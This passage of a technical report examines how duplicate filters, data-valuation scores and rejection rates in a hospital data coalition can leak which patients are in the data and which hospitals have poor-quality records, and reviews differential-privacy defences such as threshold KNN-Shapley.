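The second row shows that most of the gain comes from the filter and little from planting copies alone. The filter keeps one of two identical pictures at random, which explains the 40.9 percent. It removes the planted picture only half the time, so this attack can reliably identify at most about half the targets.

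Randomness hid most of the signal in storage, but slightly randomizing the similarity cut-off would not do so here. Debenedetti and colleagues found that their planted pictures still worked when the cut-off was up to 2 percent away from the value they expected. On average, six planted pictures remained after filtering if the target was absent and one if it was present. A larger random change might disrupt the attack, but it would also make the filter miss real duplicates or delete pictures that merely look alike.

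An operator can also create this leak without trying to remove duplicates. Debenedetti and colleagues note that one defence against poisoning sometimes flags near-copies by mistake, which would make it vulnerable to the same attack. FoolsGold, the federated defence described earlier, has a similar effect on whole clients.

### What an explicit verdict would add

These attackers saw no verdicts and could only send inputs to the finished model and look at its answers. They also had to train many models of their own, with and without the planted pictures, to learn how the answers differ. A hospital that submits a copy and receives a verdict on it doesn't need to query the finished model or train its own.

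The copy can also carry its correct label, so the test doesn't damage the model or leave anything suspicious for a reviewer to find. A can test many patients at once because thousands of accurate records look like an ordinary submission, whereas thousands of mislabelled ones might ruin the model or attract attention.

How much A learns from each verdict depends on which copy the filter keeps. If the filter deletes all copies, or keeps the one that arrived first, it will reject A's later copy of any record already in the pool. If it chooses at random between two copies, a rejection proves that the record is in the pool, but an acceptance doesn't rule it out. If A initially thought there was a 50% chance that the record was there, an acceptance would lower that to one in three. Keeping the first copy gives an advantage to the hospital that submits last, which can test its records against everyone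 else's.

Withholding the reason for a rejection weakens the inference but may not prevent it. Suppose the filter rejects every duplicate and wrongly rejects 2 percent of other records. If one in a hundred of A's patients is in another hospital's data, a rejection raises the probability that the patient is in that data from 1 to 34 percent. A could raise it further by resubmitting the record with a trivial change and seeing whether it is accepted.

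Reporting only a total is not safe either. If the filter tells A that 37 of its 10,000 records were duplicates, A can leave out one patient's record and submit the rest again. A new total of 36 reveals that that record was among the 37. The enclave could refuse repeat submissions, but then A could not correct its errors.

To learn from an exact check whether another hospital submitted a record, A must already know the whole record, except perhaps for one field whose possible values it can try in turn. But two hospitals seldom hold identical records of the same patient, because they use different software and see the patient on different days, so an exact check misses most of these duplicates. An approximate check that matches on a national health number would catch them, but A would then need only that number to find out whether another hospital had treated the patient.

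Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version of the one-missing-field attack for language models. For example, an attacker who knows the surrounding words on a health form could find the medical condition. Without a verdict, the attacker has to plant a family of strings for each possible condition and see which family the filter altered. If the attacker received an exact-match verdict, one submission per condition would be enough.

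*Curation Leaks* (2026) studies systems that use private examples to choose training data from a public pool, and tries to find out which examples are in the private set. It ranks access in the same order, treating the system's scores as the easiest to exploit, a list of selected records as harder, and the finished model alone as the hardest. The attacker needs to plant records only when limited to the finished model. The private examples correspond to a filter's secret reference data rather than to other contributors' submissions, but the comparison supports the expectation that a verdict is easier to exploit than a model.

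### Private training after a filter

Training with differential privacy would not necessarily protect the hospitals from all this. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can influence each training step and then adds random noise. Its ε describes the effect of changing one record in the data it trains on, but a filter that runs before training can turn a change to one submitted record into a change to many training records.

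Debenedetti and colleagues tested this by planting 256 near-copies of one target picture. The filter removed the near-copies only when the target was in the data, so two collections that differed in one picture before filtering differed in 256 afterwards.

They trained 128 models at various privacy settings and measured how well an attacker could tell the two cases apart. The definition of differential privacy turns such a measurement into a lower limit on the real ε, because an attack on a private system must satisfy

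true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

For example, an attack can have a true-positive rate of 98 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent only if ε is at least about 9.2. The table compares the ε guaranteed by the training method with the smallest ε the whole system could have had.

| ε promised by the training method | ε of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
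| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

For an attacker who starts at even odds about a patient, increasing ε from 1 to 7.5 raises the maximum possible confidence from 73 percent to above 99.9 percent. The training method met its privacy guarantee for the filtered data, but the patients' privacy depends on the data the hospitals submitted.

The privacy loss could in theory be larger. If one record changes 256 others, the simplest calculation allows an ε as high as 256 when the promised ε is 1. The measured values are well below this, but a stronger attack might raise them.

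*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) responds to these attacks by calculating a privacy guarantee for the whole process, including an ordinary filter without noise. It finds that this guarantee need not be much weaker than the one for private training alone. The analysis covers duplicate removal and other common steps, such as filling in missing values and rescaling. This finding is compatible with the attacks, because Debenedetti and colleagues arranged their data to make the privacy loss as large as possible. But a dishonest contributor can do the same, so the hospitals would need a rule that keeps the number of affected records small, whatever anyone submits.

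One such rule is to remove duplicates only within each hospital's own data, matching on the patient's identity. Then nothing A submits can cause the filter to delete B's records, and B's records don't affect A's verdicts. A patient could still appear in the pool up to five times, once per hospital, which would weaken the privacy guarantee for that patient from a promised ε of 1 to at most 5. The hospitals could also make the filter itself private or tune it on public data. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* warns that making a step like this private can be harder than the private training that follows.

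None of these calculations covers verdicts. DP-SGD adds noise to the model, but hospital A receives the verdict separately, without noise. An exact-match verdict that never reports a non-member as a duplicate has no finite ε.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. Leaving them in lets models memorise repeated examples. It also weakens private training, because a record that appears many times has many times the influence. They judge that these everyday risks outweigh the risk of a targeted attack, and they hope for better ways to remove duplicates.

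That argument concerns web data, where one page may appear thousands of times. The trade-off looks different for five hospitals, because their records have few copies and any attacker would be a member of the coalition. Removing duplicates within each hospital would avoid most of the memorisation without comparing patients across hospitals. This seems the better choice unless many patients attend several of the hospitals.

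### Records that were left out

A filter can also expose records that never reach the model. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies training on a selected part of a dataset, which developers do to save time or remove poor examples. It distinguishes between being in the training data and having been a candidate for it. Being a candidate can itself be sensitive if the candidates are people who took an HIV test, applied for welfare or volunteered for a clinical trial.

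A duplicate check may also reveal that another contributor's record was rejected. Suppose hospital A knows that hospital B submitted a certain patient's record, and that the filter excludes anyone with severe kidney disease. If the filter checks for duplicates only among accepted records, and does not flag A's copy, A can infer that B's record was rejected and perhaps why. Checking against every record ever submitted prevents this inference, but it reveals whether a record was submitted, as the shared query logs discussed earlier do.

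Li and colleagues' attack assumes that the selection rule is known, as it would be for a published filter. The attacker runs the rule on many overlapping sets of records and counts how often it picks each record. On CIFAR-10, they report that when the rule kept 60 percent of the candidates, the attack identified 89 percent of them, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. When the rule kept 20 percent, the attack identified 14 percent. A standard attack on the model barely did better than guessing in either case.

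The attack can plausibly predict which candidates a known rule will choose, because the attacker applies the same rule. The results on whether a picture was a candidate at all are harder to accept, because the score, as Li and colleagues define it, uses neither the trained model nor the actual selection. Two similar pictures should therefore get similar scores even if only one was a candidate. The high figures may depend on how the test sets were built, and they are weak evidence that a hospital could detect rejected patients from the rule alone.

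When the attacker did not know the rule, the attack beat standard attacks on photographs by only about five points of AUC, a ranking measure on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A hospital with verdicts on its own submissions would have more information, because each verdict comes from the actual selection.

### When a match means only "similar"

Approximate checks also make it less clear what it means for a record to be "in" the data. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took news articles that had appeared in several slightly different versions, trained language models on some of the versions, and tested whether a standard membership attack could detect that another version was missing.

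The attack could not reliably tell an article in the training data from a missing near-copy. It was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of missing articles as training data, and it kept to that rate for articles without near-copies. When a near-copy was in the training data, it wrongly flagged the missing version 99.7 percent of the time. Such attacks compare the model's behaviour with the behaviour expected if nothing like the article were in the data, and that expectation is wrong whenever a near-copy is there.

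Removing duplicates did not fix this. Liu and colleagues deleted articles that shared at least 80 percent of their short word sequences, then retrained the model. The attack was now set to allow a false-accusation rate of 5 percent, but the rate was still 92 to 99 percent for articles that were not in the training data and whose closest remaining relatives shared 50 to 80 percent of these sequences. For paraphrases with little wording in common, the rate was about 10 percent.

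This matters for anyone who uses membership inference as evidence, for example to show that a company trained on a particular article. It is much less reassuring for patients, because the same tests could tell almost perfectly whether some version of the article was in the data. If hospital A wants to know whether a patient attended a cancer clinic, it matters little whether the model was trained on Monday's scan or Thursday's.

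The type of model also matters. Language models kept a detectable trace of the exact text even when near-copies were present, but in an experiment on image classifiers, eight near-copies made the exact picture almost undetectable. For the most vulnerable pictures, the attack's advantage over guessing fell from 0.55 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital that tested its diagnostic classifier for leaks one scan at a time could therefore get a reassuring result even though the patient was still easy to detect.

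A verdict of "too similar" is similarly ambiguous. Another hospital may have the same scan, a later scan of the same patient, or a similar-looking scan of someone else. Hospital A would be less sure of its conclusion than after an exact match, though it may guess correctly most of the time for common kinds of record.

The coalition should therefore state its privacy guarantee per patient rather than per record. If a patient has 12 scans in the pool, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per scan amounts to ε = 1.2 for the patient, even if no two of the scans are similar enough for the filter to flag as duplicates.

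## Quality scores that depend on everyone else's records

A duplicate check compares contributors' records openly, and a quality score can do so indirectly, because a record adds less to a model if the pool already contains something similar. A hospital that receives a score for one of its own records can therefore learn something about the other hospitals' patients.

### Averaging over possible datasets

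The obvious way to value a record is to train the model with and without it, then compare the two versions on held-out data. This method undervalues records that are alike. If hospitals A and B both submit the same unusual case, removing either copy changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, although losing both would harm the model.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, avoids this by averaging. It adds the record to every smaller dataset that the other records could form, and averages the improvements. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, study the privacy of such scores. For a record z in a dataset of N records, the formula is

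φ(z) = (1/N) · Σₖ (1/C(N−1, k)) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)].

The first sum runs over k = 0, 1, …, N−1, and the second over every set S of k other records. C(N−1, k) is the number of such sets, and v(S) is the held-out accuracy of a model trained on S.

Suppose the pool has three records. Hospital A holds P, hospital B holds Q, which is a copy of P, and R is a different case. With no data, the model's accuracy from guessing is 50 percent. Training on P, Q or both adds 20 percentage points, and R adds 10.

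| Records already present | Accuracy without P | Accuracy with P | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| R | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| Q and R | 80% | 80% | 0 |

P adds 20 points to the empty dataset, 10 on average to a dataset of one record, and nothing to a dataset of two. P's score is the average of these three numbers, which is 10. If hospital B had not submitted Q, only the first and third rows would apply and P's score would be 20.

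Two of the conditions that define the Shapley value explain the drop. Records that contribute equally must get equal scores, and all the scores must add up to the model's total gain. Q doesn't increase the total gain or change R's score, which is 10 either way, so P and Q split the 20 points that P would have received without Q. If hospital A expected 20 and receives 10, it can infer that somebody else has a similar record.

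A neighbouring record can also raise a score. If Q had P's measurements but the wrong diagnosis, P could become more valuable because it would correct the error from Q. In either case the score reflects how P compares with the rest of the pool, so a version that ignored the other records would not measure what P adds.

### How much one score gives away

Thirty records form more than a billion subsets, and the Shapley formula needs a model trained on each. Nearest-neighbour models require far less computation. Such a model classifies a patient by a vote among the K most similar patients in the training data, and its exact Shapley values can be computed with little more than sorting the records by distance. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found this method to be the only practical way to value large amounts of healthcare data.

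They consider a trusted server that collects one record from each owner and tells each owner what their record is worth. Their example is a Mayo Clinic platform where, as they describe it, patients submit parts of their medical records and companies pay for them. An enclave could replace the server.

The attacker submits a copy of the target's record and checks its score, which tends to be lower if the target is already in the data. The attacker decides whether the score is low by comparing it with scores from simulated datasets. The researchers tested this on nine public datasets, giving the server 200 records from each and trying eight values of K, for a total of 72 settings. They measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

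The best AUC was 0.765. Only three of the 72 settings reached 0.7, and 47 were below 0.6. Some of the weaker results are probably due to chance. When Wang and colleagues later ran the attack against scores protected by noise, the AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.58, and just over half of the unprotected settings fall within that range.

AUC is also a poor measure of how many patients an attacker could identify with confidence. If the attack's estimates for members and non-members followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.765 would mean identifying about 10 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If the attack were tried on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom were in the data, it would flag about 10 members and 99 non-members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an attack is a real threat only if its precision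 is very high and the dataset also meets strict conditions. This attack's precision in the example is about 9 percent, far below that standard.

Wang and colleagues describe their attack, which used only one score per target, as a proof of concept and expect that others could improve it. In *Curation Leaks*, the attacker saw many scores, one for each image in a public pool, based on that image's similarity to the closest picture in a private set. With 1,000 private pictures, the attack identified 98.4 percent of them at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Scores that averaged over the whole private set leaked almost nothing when the set was large, but with 1,000 pictures the attack identified every one. A coalition studying a rare disease would have a set closer to the smaller size.

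Nearest-neighbour scores protect a private record that is never the closest match to anything. This was true of 98 percent of the images in one medical set, because the public pool contained few similar ones. A hospital can defeat this protection by submitting a record that resembles the record of the patient it wants to find.

### Three counts with noise

Adding noise directly to the nearest-neighbour score works badly, as an example with two records shows. Suppose the pool contains only hospital A's record, which correctly predicts which of two possible diagnoses a held-out patient has. The record raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 100 percent, so its score is 0.5. If hospital B adds a closer record with the same diagnosis, the two records share the gain and A's score falls to 0.25.

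The noise has to be large enough to hide a change of 0.25, because differential privacy must hold even for the worst possible dataset. But if 1,000 records share a gain of 0.5, their average score is 0.0005, which is 500 times smaller than that change.

Wang and colleagues therefore changed the model to a threshold version, in which every record within a fixed distance of the held-out patient votes. Whether a record votes then depends only on that record and the held-out patient, whereas in the original model a new record could push another out of the K closest.

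To score A's record, the enclave needs three counts from the rest of the pool: the number of records, the number within the distance, and the number of those that have the held-out patient's diagnosis. If A's record lies outside the distance, its score for that patient is zero. Otherwise, with two possible diagnoses, the formula simplifies to

score = (1/m) · [(y − 1/2) + (H − 1) · (y − q)].

Here m is the number of records within the distance, including A's; y is 1 if A's record has the right diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't; q is the share of the other nearby records with the right diagnosis; and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The first term compares A's record with a coin toss, and the second compares it with its neighbours. If it has no neighbours, the second term is zero. The total number of records cancels out because records outside the distance never affect the vote. The published method protects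 that total too.

The enclave then adds random noise to the counts and calculates the score from the noisy values. One record can change each count by at most one, so the three counts together have a sensitivity of √3. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 7.5.

Suppose A's record has 199 neighbours, 160 of which have the right diagnosis. The table shows the record's score with exact counts, and with noise that adds 7 to the number of neighbours and subtracts 7 from the number with the right diagnosis.

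| A's record | Score from exact counts | Score from noisy counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 0.0073 | 0.0085 |
| Mislabelled | −0.0221 | −0.0200 |

Removing one neighbour with the right diagnosis would change the correctly labelled record's exact score by less than 1 percent. The noise easily hides a change that small, but not the difference between a correct label and a wrong one. In the formula, the score for one held-out patient is always positive if A's record has that patient's diagnosis and always negative if it doesn't, and other contributors' data affect only the size of the score.

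The protection distorts scores more in sparse regions of the data. With five neighbours instead of 199, noise of this size would overwhelm the counts. For patients with a rare condition, a hospital would get scores with the right signs but nearly random sizes.

### When contributors compare their scores

The threshold version adds noise only once, to counts for the whole pool. The enclave then computes each record's score by subtracting that record from the noisy counts. Hospitals that pool their scores therefore learn nothing beyond the noisy counts and the records they already hold. If the enclave added fresh noise to every score, they could average some of the noise away. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee for one owner's record holds even if all the other owners share their scores. It also holds against a single attacker who submits many records, provided the enclave keeps using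 the same noisy counts.

To test whether the noisy scores were still useful, the researchers gave 10 percent of the records wrong labels and measured how well the scores separated these from the rest, again by AUC. The table gives results for the three datasets they report most fully, with the original nearest-neighbour score for comparison.

| Dataset | Threshold score, no noise | Threshold score, ε = 1 | Threshold score, ε = 0.1 | Original score with noise, ε = 0.1 |
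|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2DPlanes | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Phoneme | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| CPU | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

The noise made the original score useless but barely affected the threshold score. Part of the improvement came from scoring against a random 1 percent of the records, which strengthens the guarantee because any given record is probably left out of the calculation. The same sampling raised the original score's AUC to between 0.69 and 0.88, but the calculation took at least 30 times as long. Threshold scores were worse at finding records with scrambled measurements, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.81 at ε = 0.1.

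The fixed distance gives no protection by itself. Without noise, the membership attack on threshold scores reached an AUC of 0.799, slightly higher than against the original score. Adding noise at ε = 0.5 or ε = 1 reduced the AUC to about chance.

These datasets had about 2,000 records each, and every owner had one record. A hospital with thousands of records would get much weaker protection from the same per-record guarantee.

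The held-out patients get no protection. Regardless of the noise, A's record scores exactly zero if no held-out patient lies within the distance. If exactly one does, A can learn that patient's diagnosis from the sign of the score. Wang and colleagues do not analyze the privacy of the held-out set, and Fu and colleagues list it as an open problem for healthcare, where a hospital may own the held-out records. The five hospitals could avoid this problem by using public patient records for scoring, if suitable ones exist.

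### Returning one score or publishing them all

The guarantee applies when the operator sends each score only to the record's owner. Fu and colleagues warn that it generally does not cover publishing all the scores.

If the enclave published every threshold score, anyone who could match scores to patients could read diagnoses from the signs. Adding noise to the counts wouldn't prevent this, because the sign comes from the patient's own record. A data market that posts a price for each record would have the same problem, as would a coalition that publishes its scores so that members can check them.

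To publish the scores safely, the enclave would have to hide each record's effect on its own score and on all the others. Fu and colleagues find no existing mechanism that does this efficiently. Publishing one score per hospital would hide individual patients better but expose the hospital.

### Ranking good records and finding bad ones

Most Shapley scores involve training real models instead of counting neighbours. Fu and colleagues measured how much noise such scores would need. They trained a small neural network on pictures of handwritten digits and estimated every picture's score with five common methods. They flipped one label, estimated the scores again, and divided the largest change in any score by the average size of a score.

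The ratio was about 1 for a method that adds records only to subsets of one fixed size, between 4.6 and 4.9 for three other methods, and more than 100 for simple random sampling of subsets. At ε = 1, typical noise is about as large as the sensitivity, so with a ratio of 4.6, an average score of 1 would carry noise of about 4.6 in either direction.

These ratios are only a rough guide. Flipping one label tests only one possible change, so the true sensitivity could be higher. But the largest change may be in the altered picture's own score, which wouldn't matter if only its owner saw that score. Random sampling also makes the estimates unstable, which may account for much of the figure above 100.

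Averaging doesn't reduce the sensitivity of these quality scores as much as it does for an ordinary statistic such as average age, where each person appears once among many. One record belongs to half of all possible subsets, so it affects many of the terms in the average behind everybody else's score. Some of those effects are large because a model trained on a handful of records can get much better or worse when one more is added.

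Capping extreme values can also hide differences between records. Fu and colleagues found that most influence scores, which estimate a record's effect without retraining the model, were close to zero and a few were enormous. A low cap on the scores makes all the influential records look alike, and a high cap requires noise that hides the differences among the rest. Even with tight caps, the estimated sensitivity was larger than the average score.

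They had more success with TracIn, which follows a model through training and gives a record a high score if learning from it also improved the model's performance on a chosen test picture. If the training is differentially private, the enclave can calculate an owner's score from the protected training history and the owner's record without further privacy loss. Fu and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier. For each test picture, they compared the 100 highest-scoring training pictures with and without privacy noise. The table shows how many pictures the two lists shared, for TracIn and for a more elaborate version that accounts for interactions between records.

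| ε of the training | TracIn | Version with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 52% | 39% |
| 7 | 46% | 41% |
| 4 | 47% | 41% |

About half the list changed even at an ε of 68, which guarantees almost no privacy, and reducing ε to 4 made little difference. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from ordinary variation between training runs, and comparing two runs without noise would show how much. Two random lists of 100 from 50,000 pictures would share 0.2 percent of their entries on average, so the private scores still contained a lot of information.

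Fu and colleagues also mislabelled 10 percent of the training pictures and used the same two methods to find them. In this test, privacy noise reduced the methods' performance only slightly.

Noise interferes more with choosing the best 100 of 50,000 pictures than with finding mislabelled ones. Many of the pictures are almost equally good, so a little noise is enough to reorder them. A mislabelled picture usually has a score far from the rest, so it stands out even with noise added. Similarly, the threshold scores worked because noise changed their size without obscuring the difference between right and wrong labels.

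This is encouraging for a filter, which has to keep bad data out but doesn't need to distinguish the 50th most valuable hospital record from the 500th. It could divide the scores into a few broad groups or return only accept or reject, possibly with further noise added. A data market has more trouble, because it needs finer distinctions to set prices.

All of these tests used random errors, though, and a poisoner can choose data that score well. The poisons that Koh and colleagues designed to evade filters passed the tests meant to catch them, and other poisons leave every label correct. A private score that reliably finds honest mistakes could miss both kinds of poison. TracIn also produces scores only during training, which is too late for a filter that decides what enters training, unless the enclave does a trial run first.

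### Whether a useful score can be private

Fu and colleagues call the conflict between valuation and privacy "potentially a structural contradiction". Valuation measures how much one record matters, and differential privacy requires that no single record matter much. They conclude that adding noise to existing methods will not work, and that researchers need to design scores with limited sensitivity from the start.

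The threshold score is such a design, and Fu and colleagues recommend it as an example, so they disagree with Wang and colleagues mainly about how widely the approach applies. Fu and colleagues think it is restricted to local, neighbour-based tasks and doesn't extend to deep learning in general. Wang and colleagues answer part of this objection by using a public model to turn each picture or text into a list of numbers, then comparing those lists. On two image collections and two text collections, threshold scores without noise found mislabelled records with an AUC between 0.956 and 0.981. This method suits a coalition that adapts a public model to its own patients, but it would work less well if no public model represented the hospitals' data well.

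Retraining may not be a better standard. Wang and colleagues also calculated conventional Shapley scores from 10,000 models per dataset. On the nine smaller datasets with published results, these scores detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.47 to 0.55, about as well as guessing. The researchers attribute this to random differences between training runs and the inefficiency of the method. A filter would therefore lose very little on these tasks by giving up the conventional score.

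A third approach leaves the model's training unchanged and changes the noise. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Value Estimation on Private Gradients*, studied scores that average a record's contribution over k training sequences, which requires the record's owner to reveal its effect on the model k times. Keeping the total privacy loss fixed means that the variance of the noise in each release must grow in proportion to k. For the two kinds of model they analysed, this makes the variance of each measured contribution grow like k². Averaging over k contributions removes only one factor of k, so the variance of the final score still grows like k, and more computation makes the score less reliable.

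Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by reusing earlier noisy releases, which makes the noise in successive measurements related. In one version of the method, the uncertainty no longer grows with k. Their scores found wrong labels more reliably than scores with independent noise, which did little better than random selection. But they acknowledge that reducing the uncertainty doesn't necessarily recover the score a record would have had without privacy protection.

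Much of the dispute depends on what the score is for. In the example with three records, P's score fell from 20 to 10 because hospital B had a copy. A data market that wants to pay half as much for a copy has to reveal that the copy exists, because no noise can both preserve that difference and hide it. But judging whether P has the right diagnosis depends mostly on P itself and on patterns shared by many patients, so one other record makes little difference. A filter can therefore use a private score to check diagnoses, if the coalition accepts that the score won't measure how unusual a record is.

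### What repeated scoring costs

Scores use up the privacy budget as verdicts do, because the ε values of successive answers add up. Suppose the enclave adds fresh noise every time and each score adds ε = 0.1 to the privacy loss of the other hospitals' patients. If four hospitals each resubmit one record 20 times and pool their scores to learn about the fifth hospital's patients, the total ε is 8, which allows them to be nearly certain whether a patient is in the data. A hospital that wanted separate scores for 10,000 records would use up any reasonable budget in one submission. Fu and colleagues regard this as a problem for all the families of methods they studied.

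*Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs, 2025) describes a design in which an organisation representing many contributors sells noisy copies of their records. Each copy adds a fixed ε to the record's privacy loss, and the organisation caps the number of copies. The buyer averages the copies to reduce the noise and then estimates what each record is worth. In a test on online reviews, with ε = 1 for each copy, Shapley scores needed about ten rounds to identify valuable reviews reliably. By then the total ε for each review was 10, which offers almost no formal protection. The cap made the privacy loss predictable, but a cap low enough to protect the reviews would have made the scores unreliable.

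A formal guarantee can be weaker than a system's actual protection against known attacks. In *Curation Leaks*, noise at ε = 10 reduced the share of members identified from 98.4 to 1.1 percent in the attack on nearest-neighbour scores, and from 100 to 1.7 percent in the attack on averaged scores. Guessing would identify 1 percent. At ε = 100, the attacks still identified 5.4 and 33.2 percent, respectively. An operator could rely on such results to allow more scores, at the risk that someone finds a better attack.

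With the threshold method, the enclave could calculate the noisy counts once at the start of a training round and use them for every score until the round ends. Hospital A could then test as many corrections as it liked without any further privacy loss for patients in the pool. The scores would gradually go out of date as other hospitals changed their data, but A could still find out whether it had fixed a labelling error.

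Unlimited scoring would also let a poisoner test as much data as they liked, so the coalition might still want to limit submissions. Each new set of counts would also add to the privacy loss. To keep the total at ε = 1 over 20 rounds, the standard deviation of the noise for one held-out patient would have to rise from about 7.5 to 34. The scores would still be usable with 199 neighbours but not with 30.

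## Rejection rates and model improvements that reveal whose data is poor

Adding noise to quality scores can protect individual patients, but a hospital may also have secrets that identify no patient, such as how often its diagnoses are wrong or how poorly it keeps records.

A high rejection rate suggests problems with a contributor's data but doesn't identify the cause. One hospital might have a high rate because its staff enter the wrong codes, and another because it treats many refugees whose birth dates are only estimates. An outsider who sees only the rate could wrongly conclude that the second hospital's staff are careless.

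Such a mistake could be expensive. On a data market, a buyer who knows that a seller's records often fail the filter will offer less for them. The members of a coalition may also be competitors. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELLODDY, in which rival drug companies trained models together. None of them would want the others to learn that its laboratory measurements were unreliable.

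Data-protection law protects people, not institutions, so a hospital would probably have to rely on its contract with the coalition to keep its error rate secret. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) ask whether the EU's data-protection regulation should cover information about the quality of a participant's data, and leave the question open.

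### Subtracting one report from the next

Suppose the coalition publishes only its overall rejection rate, and a sixth hospital joins.

| | Records | Published rate | Rejected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 50,000 | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| Six members | 60,000 | 3.5% | 2,100 |
| Difference | 10,000 | | 1,100 |

If the earlier verdicts did not change, the filter rejected 1,100 of the newcomer's 10,000 records, or 11 percent. Neither report mentions the newcomer.

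Rounding the published rates does little to hide the newcomer's rate. With rates rounded to one decimal place, the newcomer's true rate must lie between about 10.5 and 11.5 percent. If the coalition rounded to whole percentages and published 2 and 4 percent, the range would be 8.5 to 19.5 percent, still far above the others' average. Hiding the number of records also does little. However many records the newcomer contributes, the average can rise from 2.0 to 3.5 percent only if the newcomer's own rate is above 3.5 percent.

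The calculation can go wrong if the newcomer's data affect which older records the filter rejects. Suppose 300 of the newcomer's records match records already in the pool, and the filter deletes every copy. Then 300 of the 1,100 additional rejections are older records, and the newcomer's rate is 8 percent. If the filter always rejects the oddest 2 percent of the pool, the published rate is useless because it stays at 2 percent whoever joins.

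Members can learn more than outsiders because they can subtract their own results from the total. If hospital A had 100 of the original 1,000 rejections, it knows that the other four had 900 between them. If four of the five hospitals compare their numbers, they can work out the fifth's exactly.

### Ranking participants by how the model improves

Even if a coalition publishes no rejection rates, its model can still reveal whose data is poor. This has mostly come up in federated learning, where researchers have tried to hide each client's update from the server with secure aggregation. Each pair of clients agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The server receives only scrambled updates, but the random numbers cancel when it adds the updates up, leaving the correct total.

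An attacker can still learn something about the clients from the total. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists an attack that infers private properties of participants' data from the shared model, even with secure aggregation. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) concerns attacks that link such a property to a particular client. Such a property could be an unusual patient population.

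Pejó, Tótth and Biczók looked at data quality. In their setting, a random group of clients takes part in each round, and the observer knows who was in the group. The observer also has a small test set and measures how much the model improves each time. Three rules turn the improvements into scores:

- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, every client in it gains a point.
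- If a round improves the model less than the next round does, every client in it loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, every client in it loses a point.

The rules work because a model normally improves less with each round of training, so a round that improves it more than the previous one did is unusual. Here is an invented example with five clients.

| Round | Clients | Change in accuracy (points) | Effect on scores |
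|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | +10 | None |
| 2 | C, D | +3 | C and D lose a point, because round 3 does better |
| 3 | A, E | +5 | A and E gain a point |
| 4 | B, D | −1 | B and D lose a point |

D is now last with −2. B has −1, perhaps only because it shared a round with D. Over many rounds with random groups, this kind of bad luck should even out.

Pejó and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with two kinds of neural network. They used 5, 25 or 100 participants, of whom 2, 5 or 10 respectively took part in each of 100 rounds. They varied data quality by replacing labels at random, from none of the best participant's labels to all of the worst participant's. The inferred quality ranking matched the true ranking better than chance in all 12 combinations, but became less accurate as the number of participants grew.

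These differences in quality were very large. With five participants, the shares of randomised labels were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Two hospitals with error rates of 2 and 11 percent would be much harder to tell apart. The participants' data were otherwise alike. If one hospital treated different kinds of patients from the rest, its rounds might improve the model less even if all its labels were correct.

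The method fails completely if every participant contributes to every round, because then everyone gets the same score. Hiding who took part in each round also defends against it, as does giving each new model only to the clients chosen for the next round. Adding enough noise to hide a participant's entire contribution would also hide the quality of its data, but Pejó and colleagues expect that much noise to make the model much less useful.

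The same scores can help a defender. In one test, a saboteur sent the reverse of its honest update. Among five participants, it scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average, but among 100 the gap was only 1.4 to 5 points. Free riders, who sent empty updates, were harder to catch. With one among 25 participants, the gap ranged from 0 to 6.6 points. Pejó and colleagues also used the scores to give less weight to rounds with poor participants, which made training smoother and the final model more accurate.

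*Detect & Score* (2025) judges the method too inaccurate to detect misbehaviour on its own, because it relies on the random choice of clients. The paper therefore combines the method's scores with group testing, in which the server examines the combined updates of smaller groups. Smaller groups make the culprit easier to find but hide each honest participant's update among fewer others.

Five hospitals would normally all take part in every round, and an enclave that trains on the whole pool has no rounds with different groups to compare. Contributors can instead compare versions of the model trained before and after the membership changes. If accuracy on a public test falls from 88 to 86 percent after a sixth hospital joins, the others will suspect its data. This evidence is weaker than a count of rejected records because accuracy also varies by chance from one training run to the next.

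### Scores for whole organisations

Some coalitions want to measure each member's contribution openly. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) describe hospitals that divide reimbursement according to how much each site helps detect rare conditions, and marketplaces that drop suppliers whose scores are too low. The usual scores are the Shapley value and leave-one-out, a simpler comparison of the model with and without a contribution, both described earlier for single records.

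A low score may depend more on the scoring method than on the hospital. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues trained a model with five participants and again randomised between 0 and 100 percent of their labels. They compared a Shapley estimate with a score based on how closely each participant's update matched the combined update. The server combined updates using either ordinary averaging or Krum, a version of Multi-Krum that keeps only one update. The table shows each participant's share of the total score.

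| Randomised labels | Similarity, averaging | Similarity, Krum | Shapley estimate, averaging |
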